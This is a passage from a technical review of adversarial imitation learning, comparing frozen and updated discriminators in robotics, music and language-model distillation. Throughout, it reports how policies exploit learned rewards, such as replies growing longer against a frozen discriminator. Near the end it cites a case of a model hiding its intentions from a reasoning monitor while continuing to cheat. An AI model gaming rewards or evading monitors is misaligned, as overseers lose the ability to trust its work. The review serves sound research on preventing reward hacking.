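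*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) still lists mode collapse as one of the main weaknesses of AMP and similar methods. A common remedy is to give the policy and the discriminator an extra input that specifies a type of motion. If the input is a label such as "walk" or "jump", the policy can less easily drop a whole type, though it can still collapse within each one. *T-GMP* (2026) applies a version of this to humanoids on different terrains, because standard AMP can merge distinct walking styles into one. Its discriminator also receives information about the terrain.

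Extra inputs do not always prevent collapse. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ASE, a successor to AMP that uses a learned code to select behaviours. After training on two hours of combat recordings, the character stayed upright when given random codes but mostly repeated small arm swings. In simulated two-character fights, adding an AMP reward to hand-written rewards made the movement more realistic but led to repetitive punching. Tan and colleagues judged this from example motions and were promoting a rival method. Without the AMP reward, the fighters mostly stood close together and landed no coherent strikes, so the AMP reward was not the only cause of the dull fights.

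Mo and colleagues argue that a discriminator rewards motions that are plausible in general, whether or not they suit the current command, and so pulls the policy towards the motions that appear most often in the recordings. Their method estimates which recorded motions resemble behaviour that has worked better than expected in a similar situation, and gives those motions more weight. It improved AMP's task return on all five tasks, including dodging and dribbling a ball, and on four of them it needed less training to reach a set level of performance. The gains suggest that natural but irrelevant recordings were holding the policy back under ordinary AMP.

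### How a discriminator comes to rely on irrelevant details

A discriminator can also tell the expert from the policy by details unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this becomes more likely as the policy improves, because the task-relevant differences disappear.

Suppose a robot's gripper holds a block in 90% of the expert's images and 10% of the policy's, and that, independently, a certain background pattern is three times as common in the expert's images. For an image with both features, an ideal discriminator computes a log density ratio of log 9 + log 3, or about 2.2 + 1.1. Once the policy holds the block as often as the expert does, the block's term falls to 0 while the background's stays at 1.1, so only the background still separates the two sets of images.

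A weak cue that the policy cannot change does little harm, because it affects the score in the same way whatever the policy does. A set of details that identifies every expert image is more harmful, because the discriminator can then be almost perfectly accurate while giving the policy a low score for good and bad behaviour alike.

Żołna and colleagues found this in a task where a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block. People controlled the arm remotely to record 100 demonstrations, and the discriminator scored camera images. The environment also had a true reward of 1 for each step on which the block was lifted, up to 200 per attempt. The imitation methods did not train on this reward, so it could serve as the gold reward.

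With only the red block on the table, a policy trained with a standard discriminator and a rule for stopping attempts early scored about 165. When the researchers added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. No new attempt began with exactly the same arrangement, so the discriminator could identify the policy's images no matter how well the arm lifted the red block.

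Two further tests support this explanation. When training attempts started with block positions taken from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use memorized positions to distinguish the policy's attempts from the demonstrations, and the policy performed much better. The researchers also recorded 25 new human demonstrations. The standard discriminator scored the original demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified successful human behaviour as the policy's.

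They then replaced the learned discriminator with fixed rewards of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every policy image. On the simple lifting task, policies trained this way still achieved about half the score of the new method, probably because the training data included the expert's demonstrations. With the extra blocks, the policies made no progress, so a discriminator that always distinguishes expert images from policy images can still be nearly useless as a reward.

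The policy received a low learned reward whatever it did, so the reward provided little signal for improvement. This is neither exploitation nor overoptimization in the strict sense, because the policy did not find a way to earn a high learned reward with bad behaviour.

The researchers' remedy, TRAIL, uses images that should contain no information about the task: the first 10 frames of each demonstration and each policy attempt, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator correctly identifies at least half of these images, training reverses its loss on them, so that it unlearns the details it used to tell them apart. TRAIL also stops an attempt once its score has stayed above that attempt's median for 10 steps. This keeps most successful behaviour out of the policy's data, so the discriminator can still use success to recognise the expert.

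TRAIL scored about 155 on the simple lifting task and 180 with the extra blocks. Early stopping alone had not been enough, which suggests that the unlearning step was important. General methods for preventing overfitting did not replace this step, but they still helped. Without random changes to the images, such as to their brightness and cropping, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

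AMP should be less vulnerable to this problem, because its discriminator receives a short list of body features and no images. But the simulated body differs from the actor's, and a discriminator could use small differences that the policy cannot remove. Żołna and colleagues mention this risk in earlier work with motion capture. Their remedy would also be harder to apply to AMP, because AMP's attempts start from the middle of recorded movements, so even the first frames contain information about style.

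### Looking for cues that hold across settings

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, look for a remedy that does not require task-free images. They compare the problem to an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. A camera operator rewarded for pictures that the classifier calls cows might end up photographing grass. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest that a policy could similarly learn to pursue irrelevant features of the expert's data, with results similar to reward hacking.

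The method assumes that a useful feature separates the expert from the policy in the same way in every setting, and that an accidental one does not. The settings might be demonstrations by different experts or policy data from different stages of training. If the discriminator's features are equally reliable in every setting, multiplying its output by a constant w should not lower the loss in any of them, so the loss should be lowest at w = 1. For each setting, the method adds a penalty equal to the square of the loss's slope with respect to w at w = 1.

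In a two-dimensional navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann's penalized discriminator did better than the unpenalized one in only 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table, although they describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive.

The penalty was more successful on simulated walking robots. With a training method that reuses old policy data, it raised a four-legged robot's true reward from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. A gradient penalty raised it to 3,292. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the new penalty raised the reward from 942 to 2,353, but the expert scored 9,019. These gains show that the penalty can help, but not which irrelevant features, if any, it removed. The experiment with extra blocks is much better evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could make them useless to the discriminator.

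### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A discriminator that is too accurate gives the policy little to learn from, which Li and colleagues describe as a common problem early in training. But *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a discriminator on a language model's reasoning, warns that updating the discriminator too little leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. The method therefore updates the discriminator several times for each policy update and caps the reward.

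Two recent experiments suggest that no intermediate discriminator strength is safe. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-arm policy to put objects on a plate by imitating a more successful policy. Their first discriminator soon reached 99.8% accuracy, but the trained policy's success rate fell from 26.2% to 25.4%. With a weaker discriminator, whose accuracy was between 70% and 80%, the success rate stayed at about 26%.

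The discriminator may not have caused the failure. A later run with a similar discriminator but a much higher policy learning rate reached 68.8%, and further training raised this to 76.6%. The runs also differed in other ways, so they do not isolate the cause. Separately, the researchers replaced the reward with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. A temporary rise in success is therefore poor evidence that the policy is learning anything from the discriminator.

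The successful version's discriminator received only the arm's joint positions, so it could not distinguish an arm that had placed an object from one that had made the same movements while holding nothing. In one attempt, the policy put the object on the plate and then took it off again. The best policy succeeded at some point in 76.6% of attempts, but the object was in place at the end of only 58.6%. However, a comparison policy trained without a discriminator had an even larger gap, so the missing object information may not be the main cause of the gap.

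Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, report a similarly poor result, but with the opposite pattern of accuracy. Their policies played Klask, a table-top game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. Training looked healthy, with a stable loss and an accuracy of 55% to 60%, but the policy played passively and kept drifting towards the centre.

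Sohm and colleagues tested the discriminator by varying only the distance between peg and ball. The score always fell as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned to associate good play with staying near the ball. But its estimated probability moved only between 0.50 and 0.52. The policy commanded its maximum speed of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, although the expert never exceeded 0.2 metres per second. They note that the discriminator may have distinguished policy from expert by speed alone, which would be another case of an easy cue displacing a useful one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the discriminator's low accuracy, unless the accuracy stayed low because they paused its training whenever it became too accurate.

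### Comparison with reply length in reward models

Reply length is the best-known false cue in language reward models. Like block positions, it separates the good examples from the others in the training data without being what makes them good.

The reward model learns a preference for length from people's choices, before the policy starts to train. The block positions in the demonstrations became a cue because a training program labelled examples by their source, even though nobody preferred those positions. They became more important as the policy improved.

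The consequences also differ. A language model can lengthen its replies, so it can exploit a preference for length and raise its score while quality stalls. The robot arm could not change where the blocks started, so it had almost no way to raise its low score, and learning stopped.

The policy can control some of a discriminator's false cues, such as the speed of a peg or the length of a reply. If expert replies average 200 words and the policy's average 100, an ideal discriminator will give more reward to longer replies, whether or not the extra words are useful. Once the policy's replies are as long as the expert's, updates to the discriminator remove this advantage, and even longer replies start to lose reward. The discriminator therefore has a target length, which a reward model fitted to human choices lacks.

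The reward-sign problem resembles length bias more closely than the block-position problem does. A reward that is never negative and arrives at every step directly favours longer attempts, just as a length-biased reward model favours longer replies. Updating the discriminator does not reliably remove this effect, since the looping policy earned more than the expert even with a discriminator trained perfectly against it. Updates protect better against a false cue in the discriminator's own score. A frozen discriminator lacks even that protection, so replies can keep getting longer as a model trains against it.

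## Experiments comparing frozen and continually updated discriminators

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher from the teacher's written replies alone. The researchers trained one student against a frozen discriminator and another against one that kept learning, which is the closest thing so far to a direct test of what freezing does. The student trained against the frozen discriminator wrote longer and longer replies.

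### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Chi and colleagues collected replies from their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The students were five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, and gives one score to a whole reply. Training has four steps:

1. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's replies by ordinary supervised training. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's.
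2. In two further passes, the student writes eight replies to each prompt and the discriminator scores them.
3. The program updates the student to make the higher-scoring replies more likely.
4. It then updates the discriminator on eight pairs, each consisting of the teacher's reply and one of the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

In step 3, the program subtracts the average score of the eight replies from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 101 and 103 therefore have the same effect as scores of 1 and 3. If the discriminator starts scoring every reply higher by the same amount, the student's training does not change.

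For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues gave the student the same supervised pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its replies for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's replies averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. The program cut off any reply at 1,536 tokens. With the co-trained discriminator, the researchers found no sign of exploitation over what they call thousands of steps, although two passes come to only about 1,600.

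Small differences in length after supervised training may explain how this began. On the main test set, all five students wrote shorter replies than the teacher, by up to 3%. A discriminator could learn from this difference to treat extra length as a sign of the teacher. A frozen discriminator would have been trained on few overlong student replies, so its score could keep rising well past the teacher's usual length. A co-trained discriminator receives overlong replies as negative examples as soon as the student writes them.

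*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar failure in video, where a generator learned to exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates. It proposes continually refitting the reward model on real videos and the generator's latest samples, because collecting new preference labels would be too slow.

### Other differences between the two runs

The two GAD runs differed in how the discriminator was first trained, as well as in whether it was later frozen. The frozen discriminator had made two passes over replies from an unchanging student. The co-trained one had made only one pass, over replies from a student that was still improving, before its scores began to affect the student. The two discriminators may therefore have differed in accuracy, or in the cues they relied on, before the student trained on either one's scores.

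This could matter because GAD is sensitive to the balance between student and discriminator. Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, score the quality of the students' answers, with 50 meaning as good as GPT-4o's own. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised training alone.

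The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.001. If every token in a 300-token reply became twice as probable, the penalty would be about 0.2, small next to scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Both runs presumably used the same weight, so the weak penalty does not explain why only one failed. But a stronger penalty might have produced a usable student even with the frozen discriminator, since Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts much like early stopping. Ending the run before step 300 might also have worked.

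The main GAD results have a further complication. For each experiment, the researchers chose the saved version of the student with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose replies were of acceptable length. This does not affect the comparison at step 300, but it does mean that the published scores cannot show whether co-training controls length by itself. Even after this selection, the students trained with GAD wrote longer replies than the teacher's average of 329 tokens:

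| Student | Before training | Supervised training only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 329 | 320 | 395 |

The discriminator kept these lengths from growing uncontrollably but left them 13% to 33% above the teacher's, where an ideal one would have pulled them back towards the teacher's. Some of the gain in quality may also come from length, because GPT-4o was told to rate the level of detail.

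The frozen run collapsed so fast and so far that updating probably did make a difference, but it is hard to tell how much. A cleaner experiment would copy the student and the discriminator at the end of the joint warm-up, then train two students from that point, with the discriminator frozen in one run and updated in the other.

### Keeping older replies in the discriminator's data

Ma and colleagues compared standard GAD, which updates the discriminator on only the newest replies, with a version that also reuses some of the student's earlier replies. They used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as students and 192,014 replies from GPT-5-Chat. In each update, the second version took half of its 256 comparisons from the current student and half from a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons, which covers about 16 steps. The older comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator got the same amount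 of training in both versions. The student still trained only on its new replies.

Three judge models scored the results on four sets of prompts. The pool scored higher than standard GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points across the four sets, depending on the student and the judge. Ma and colleagues caution that these are not 24 independent tests, because they share prompts and reference answers, and that three training runs per student are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

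The experiment also provides a check on GAD by a different group, at Meta. Standard GAD beat supervised training alone on average under every judge, by margins ranging from 0.1 points for the Qwen student to 2.4 for the Llama student, both under the same judge.

In one run of each version, the researchers also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's reply above the current student's:

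| | New replies only | With older replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy** | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| **Standard deviation over time** | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| **Lowest accuracy** | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| **Times below 50%, out of 748** | 6 | 1 |

When accuracy falls below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's replies above the teacher's more often than not. The reward is then likely to push the student in the wrong direction until an update corrects the discriminator. Accuracy rarely fell this low, even without the pool. Each student produced its own replies, so the figures depend on the student as well as the discriminator, and a steadier student could account for some of the improvement.

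The average accuracy of about 90% means neither student came close to being indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat. The students therefore never reached a perfect match, at which the reward would have stopped giving them an incentive to change.

The replay buffer that Peng and colleagues used for AMP works on the same principle but gives old behaviour much more weight, since only about 4% of the buffer comes from the latest round. A new fault in 10% of the policy's latest behaviour therefore accounts for about one of the 256 negative examples in an AMP update, compared with about 13 in an update by Ma and colleagues. The AMP discriminator should react more steadily but correct new faults more slowly, although AMP makes several discriminator updates per round.

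AMP's buffer covers only about 24 of at least 24,000 training rounds, or at most about 0.1% of a run, while the pool covers 16 of 748 steps, or about 2%. Neither would protect against a fault that returns after a long absence.

A shared buffer could also fill with whichever movement the policy performs most often. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trains one policy on several styles, avoids this by giving each style its own discriminator and buffer.

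### Frozen rewards in control tasks

In simulated control tasks, *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward that never trained on the policy's behaviour with one that trained on it continually. The method starts with a diffusion model that learns how an expert's state changes from one moment to the next. The researchers add noise to the next state and the model predicts that noise, with a larger error when the change is less familiar. The simplest reward is the negative of this error.

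Huang and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit such a model when it is frozen, by finding states where the error is low even though they look nothing like the expert's. They therefore turned the model into a discriminator. It receives a label, "expert" or "agent", and computes its error under each:

D = sigmoid( λ (error under "agent" − error under "expert") )

Here λ sets how sharply the score responds. The model trains continually to give the expert's behaviour a high D and the policy's a low one. If the policy finds a strange state with a low error, the model can learn to predict that state better under the "agent" label, which lowers D.

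The experiments compared frozen and continually updated discriminators on eight tasks, including mazes, a walking robot, opening a door and driving a car, with five runs per task. Policies trained with the frozen discriminator learned poorly on most tasks, though not on closing a drawer, while those trained with the updated one matched or beat the best rival method on all eight. Attempts had a fixed length in every task except driving, so a policy usually could not gain by surviving longer or ending an attempt early.

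These results are consistent with the warning about exploitation but do not prove it. A policy can have a low success rate either because it exploits its reward or because the reward gives it too little guidance. The two versions also differ in their reward formulas, and the frozen one was trained only on expert data. In a further test on two tasks, training failed when the researchers removed the loss that teaches the model to separate expert from policy. Removing that loss also leaves the "agent" half of the model untrained, so training may have failed because the score was meaningless.

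*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a reward model trained on the policy's early experience and then frozen. The experiment gives clearer evidence of overoptimization, but only in one run, where the predicted total reward rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The other runs did not show this pattern, and the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

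Updating would not have helped in those tasks because the environment's reported reward was flawed, and a reward model that kept learning from it would have learned the flaw. AMP avoids this danger because its labels record only where a movement came from. The protection from updating depends on whether the new labels are correct, but AMP's labels can be correct without measuring a movement's quality.

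A direct comparison for motion discriminators would be useful, but most motion research assumes that updating is necessary. Mo and colleagues (2026), for instance, update AMP's discriminator throughout training, even while they train an additional network on top of it. *ASE* (2022) reuses a discriminator without updating it, but notes that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often learn unnatural behaviour that exploits its quirks. The new policy in *ASE* only selects among skills that an earlier policy had learned, so it has fewer ways to exploit the discriminator. Some later motion rewards are also fixed and work well, with other precautions.

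### How often to update

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies in one simulator for use in another with different physics, such as one where a faulty joint works again. For a two-legged runner and a walker, they updated the discriminator every 10, 50, 500 or 1,000 training steps and measured the true task reward.

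More frequent updates generally gave better results, but updating every 10 steps was no better than every 50. The evidence is less consistent for a simulated arm that had to reach a target. Guo and colleagues state that frequent updates were also better for the arm, but they list its best interval as 1,000 steps, out of a range from 50 to 2,000.

A discriminator that updates less often also gets less training in total, so the worse results may come from a poorly trained discriminator and not from exploitation of an outdated one. The discriminator also had a limited role in this method. After rearrangement, the reward is

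reward = ρ × task reward + (1 − ρ) × discriminator's reward

where ρ is how likely the latest change of state is in the target simulator divided by how likely it is in the training simulator. If the two simulators agree, ρ is 1 and the discriminator has no effect. The experiment is therefore only loose evidence about AMP, where the style reward counts at every step.

### Using a discriminator to protect another reward

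In AMP, the discriminator constrains a policy that is also trained on a task reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, use a discriminator in the same way for a model that plays chords to a live melody. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. Its main reward comes from frozen networks that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on that reward learned to repeat a few simple chords, which fit well enough but bored the musicians who played with them.

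Wu and colleagues added a co-trained discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in a dataset of songs. Like AMP's discriminator, it receives no information about the task, so it does not see the melody. They measured harmony as the fraction of time the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity with a score that estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| | Harmony | Diversity |
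|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Songs in the test data | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in the discriminator, so comparing them gives good evidence that the discriminator restored diversity. The improvement held across three runs and on a separate collection of songs. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. All of these runs already had a KL penalty, which had not prevented the repetition.

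In a study with 12 experienced musicians, the system with the discriminator received the highest average ratings. It did significantly better than ReaLchords, an earlier system, on how quickly it adapted and how much control the players felt they had. However, ReaLchords had also trained on less varied data, so the discriminator may not explain all of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator rarely. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated it once every five. After that, they updated it only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which happened 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates. The reward is −log(1 − D), so this threshold corresponds to D of about 0.63, when the discriminator has begun to classify the model's chords as real. A discriminator can therefore be useful while staying fixed for long stretches, provided it is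 updated when the policy's outputs begin to pass as real. But Wu and colleagues did not test one that stayed frozen throughout.

The discriminator also did not prevent every kind of exploitation. The full system has hand-written penalties for invalid output, silence, stopping early and excessive repetition. When the researchers removed all four, the model produced sequences that broke the format for writing chords, although none of the real songs did. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Training may have favored these sequences because they earned a higher reward from the networks that judge fit, despite a low one from the discriminator. If so, the update rule would have made the problem worse, because the discriminator stops learning when the reward it gives is low.

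Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity to 26.3. Letting the discriminator compare the chords with the melody also reduced both measures, probably because it memorized particular songs, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorized block positions.

### The limits of updating

Each discriminator update changes the reward that the policy is trained to raise. In the *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* test with a paused policy, the range of scores depended heavily on when the policy was paused. A policy that keeps adapting to these changes may lose useful behaviour. GAD removes part of the problem by comparing replies only within a group, but when the group's eight scores are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, including random ones.

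Discriminators can also forget. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that first invents answers and then, after an update, starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the newest replies gets many examples of refusals and hardly any of invention, so its score for invented answers may drift upwards until the student returns to them.

Keeping older replies limits this in a way that is easy to calculate. If half of the comparisons are old, then

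total loss = 0.5 × loss on new replies + 0.5 × loss on old replies

Losses cannot be negative, so a total of 0.2 means that the loss on old replies is at most 0.4. The discriminator therefore cannot reach a low total while getting the old replies badly wrong. But training on old replies also moves the score away from the density ratio for the current student. Ma and colleagues prove that using old replies is worthwhile if it reduces the variance of the learned reward by more than the square of the error it introduces. They assume that this condition holds, and the gains in their experiments suggest that it often does.

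Scores from different stages of training are also not comparable, so they don't reliably indicate when to stop. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose among saved students.

One partial solution is to score the same examples with different versions of the discriminator. Ma and colleagues did this with the final discriminators from their two methods, using eight replies to each of 128 prompts. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.80, so the rankings were mostly similar, but the discriminators would sometimes have rewarded different replies. Repeating this test every few hundred steps would show how much a discriminator's scoring had changed and whether it still penalized the faults it had penalized earlier.

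The most serious concern is that the policy and its evaluator may settle on shared errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that the two often stabilize blind spots instead of removing them as they adapt to each other. The danger is greatest when a language model learns from its own judgments of its replies, because nothing outside the loop can correct a mistake. The survey suggests that such systems still need human preference data. It also describes a model that developers trained against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions in that reasoning while continuing to cheat.

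One remedy the survey recommends is adversarial training, because it trains the evaluator to detect differences instead of agreeing with the policy. AMP and GAD also use fixed outside references, which are recordings in AMP and the teacher's replies in GAD. As long as every update includes these examples, the discriminators cannot drift into giving high scores to arbitrary outputs.

A continually updated discriminator can still fail to penalize a policy's error if the reference data or the discriminator's inputs do not reveal it, as with wasted torque in AMP. Similarly, if GPT-5-Chat confidently states something false and the student learns to do the same, further updates to the discriminator will not correct the error.

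Correcting errors of this kind takes information from outside the loop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the source. During training, this model periodically reviews the policy's replies and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge model applies the penalties to every reply. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward-model score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already found, which suggests that the policy developed new ones.

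## Experiments with fixed learned rewards designed to withstand optimization

Two methods for simulated characters are evidence that a learned reward can stay reliable without training on the policy's mistakes. Each learns its reward from recorded motion alone, before any policy exists, and the reward network stays fixed while policies train on it. On most motions, the resulting policies are about as good as those trained with AMP.

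An AMP discriminator trains only on the recordings and the motion the policy has been producing. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* tests how such a discriminator scores other motion, using recorded walking distorted by increasing amounts. The average score fell with distance from the recordings, as it should, but the scores at any one distance varied widely. A new policy that produces such motion may get a high score by luck. A fixed reward gets no later corrections, so it must score such motion accurately from the start.

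### Scoring motion by adding and removing noise

Both methods start by adding random noise to recorded motion. In the more common form,

noisy motion = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where x is the recorded motion as a list of numbers, ε is a list of random numbers, and a (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the original survives. A network receives the noisy motion and learns to predict ε. To do this well, it has to learn which motions are common. If no recorded walker bends a knee backwards, for example, a backward knee in the noisy version is probably noise.

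The same network can then score new motion by its prediction error, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The error is larger for unfamiliar motion because the network wrongly identifies part of it as noise.

With little noise, the network trains only on motion very close to the recordings, so its predictions are unreliable anywhere else. Heavy noise spreads the training examples over a much larger region, which is likely to include the stumbling of an untrained policy. But it also hides detail, so the network can predict the noise well regardless of the underlying motion. Both methods therefore use several noise levels.

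### NEAR and its changing noise levels

NEAR's network takes a change from one body state to the next and outputs a single number, the energy. The sign is chosen so that high energy means close to the recordings. Training makes the slope of the energy point from a noisy motion back towards the original, so a policy that climbs the slope should approach recorded motion.

The noise has 50 levels, with standard deviations from 20 down to 0.01. The policy starts with the noisiest level, which covers the widest range of motion. The program moves to the next level once the policy's average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return falls too much. This is meant to give the policy broad guidance early in training and stricter guidance as it improves.

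In practice, the energy at each level is the same network output divided by that level's standard deviation. Moving to the next level therefore multiplies every energy by about 1.17, which makes the reward steeper but does not change how it ranks motions. This may explain why changing levels made little difference to walking, where the pose error was 0.51 metres when the level changed and 0.49 when it was fixed. Changing levels seemed to help with a crane pose (0.94 metres against 1.38), although the runs at a fixed level varied greatly.

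The last step limits the reward to between −1 and 1:

reward = tanh( (r − recent average) / 10 )

Here r is the energy, plus any task reward, and tanh is an S-shaped function. The resulting reward is at most 1, even when the energy is very wrong. The recent average changes as the policy improves, so the reward is not completely fixed even though the network is.

The researchers trained NEAR and AMP five times on each motion, using only the learned rewards. They measured pose error and smoothness. They calculated smoothness from the frequencies in the pelvis's path, and it is best when close to the recorded value.

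| Motion (number of clips) | Pose error: NEAR | Pose error: AMP | Smoothness: NEAR | Smoothness: AMP | Smoothness: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.3 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
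| Spin-kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

NEAR was closer to the recorded smoothness on four of the six motions, but AMP had lower pose error on four. NEAR's almost perfect smoothness on the mummy walk is weak evidence of good imitation. Its characters averaged 0.33 metres per second, compared with 0.73 in the recording, and their speeds varied so much between runs that in some runs they probably hardly walked.

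The researchers attribute the poor results on single clips to the difficulty of learning a whole distribution from so little data, whereas a discriminator only has to separate two groups. They also found that policies tended to get stuck if the recordings contained the same movement forwards and backwards equally often. The network receives only two successive states, so it may score rocking between two poses as highly as completing the movement.

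### One frozen model for 100 styles

The second method, score-matching motion priors (SMP), does well even on single clips. Across six clips, Mu and colleagues measured an average position error of 4.6 centimetres for both SMP and AMP. So not all noise-based rewards share NEAR's trouble with single clips.

SMP scores ten successive frames of motion. For its largest test, Mu and colleagues trained one diffusion model on more than 20 hours of people moving in 100 styles, such as "Chicken", "Zombie" and "HighKnees". The style label is an extra input, so changing the label turns the same frozen network into a different reward. The formula is

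r = exp( −w × average of (error / μ) over three noise levels )

where the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, μ is a running mean of that error at each level, and w sets how strict the reward is. With w = 4, a motion whose error equals the running mean earns 0.018. Half that error earns 0.14 and a tenth earns 0.67. The reward can never exceed 1.

Dividing by μ means the scale of this reward can also shift during training. Mu and colleagues found that without the division, the average error on three acrobatic clips rose from 5.7 to 17.6 centimetres, and the results depended much more on which diffusion model they had trained.

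The researchers compared SMP with ordinary AMP and with a frozen AMP discriminator. For the frozen version, they first trained a policy and a discriminator together, then used that discriminator, without further updates, to train a new policy on the same task. This directly tests the effect of freezing a motion discriminator. To measure style, they trained a separate classifier to recognize the 100 styles.

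| Test | Task reward only | Frozen discriminator | AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style accuracy, average of 12 styles | – | 0.205 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Task return with those styles | – | 0.771 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.243 | 0.634 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a target | 0.615 | 0.101 | 0.737 | 0.793 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| Matching a speed | 0.905 | 0.158 | 0.904 | 0.918 |

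In the "AeroPlane" style, policies trained with the frozen discriminator reached the target as well as the others, with a return of 0.871, but their style accuracy was 0. The discriminator's accuracy also fell as the new policies trained, so it increasingly misclassified their motion as recorded motion. Mu and colleagues conclude that the policies were exploiting its errors. This is probably the closest published result on motion discriminators to reward-model overoptimization, because the learned score improved while an independent measure of style was very poor.

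The experiment is a hard test for a frozen discriminator. Late in successful training, a discriminator learns to distinguish recordings from good imitations, so it may no longer reliably score the clumsy motion of a policy that has just started training. A discriminator trained on many kinds of bad motion might work better. Results also varied between runs. For the "Zombie" style, accuracy averaged 0.649 with a standard deviation of 0.563, which suggests that some runs learned the style and others missed it entirely.

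### Why SMP did better than the frozen discriminator

Both rewards came from frozen networks, and the policies were trained in the same simulator. Physics rules out some exploits, since a simulated body cannot hover or jump instantly between poses as a generated animation can. The policies trained on the frozen discriminator failed even under these physical constraints.

Limiting the reward is also not enough. Mu and colleagues tested a version of SMP with the same exponential formula but a single, randomly chosen noise level. On a backflip, policies trained with this version tended to stand still or fall backwards, and the position error was 19.5 centimetres instead of 6.9. The random level made the reward very noisy. Across 1,024 scorings of one clip, the variance of the error was 1.14 with random levels and about 0.00001 with three fixed levels.

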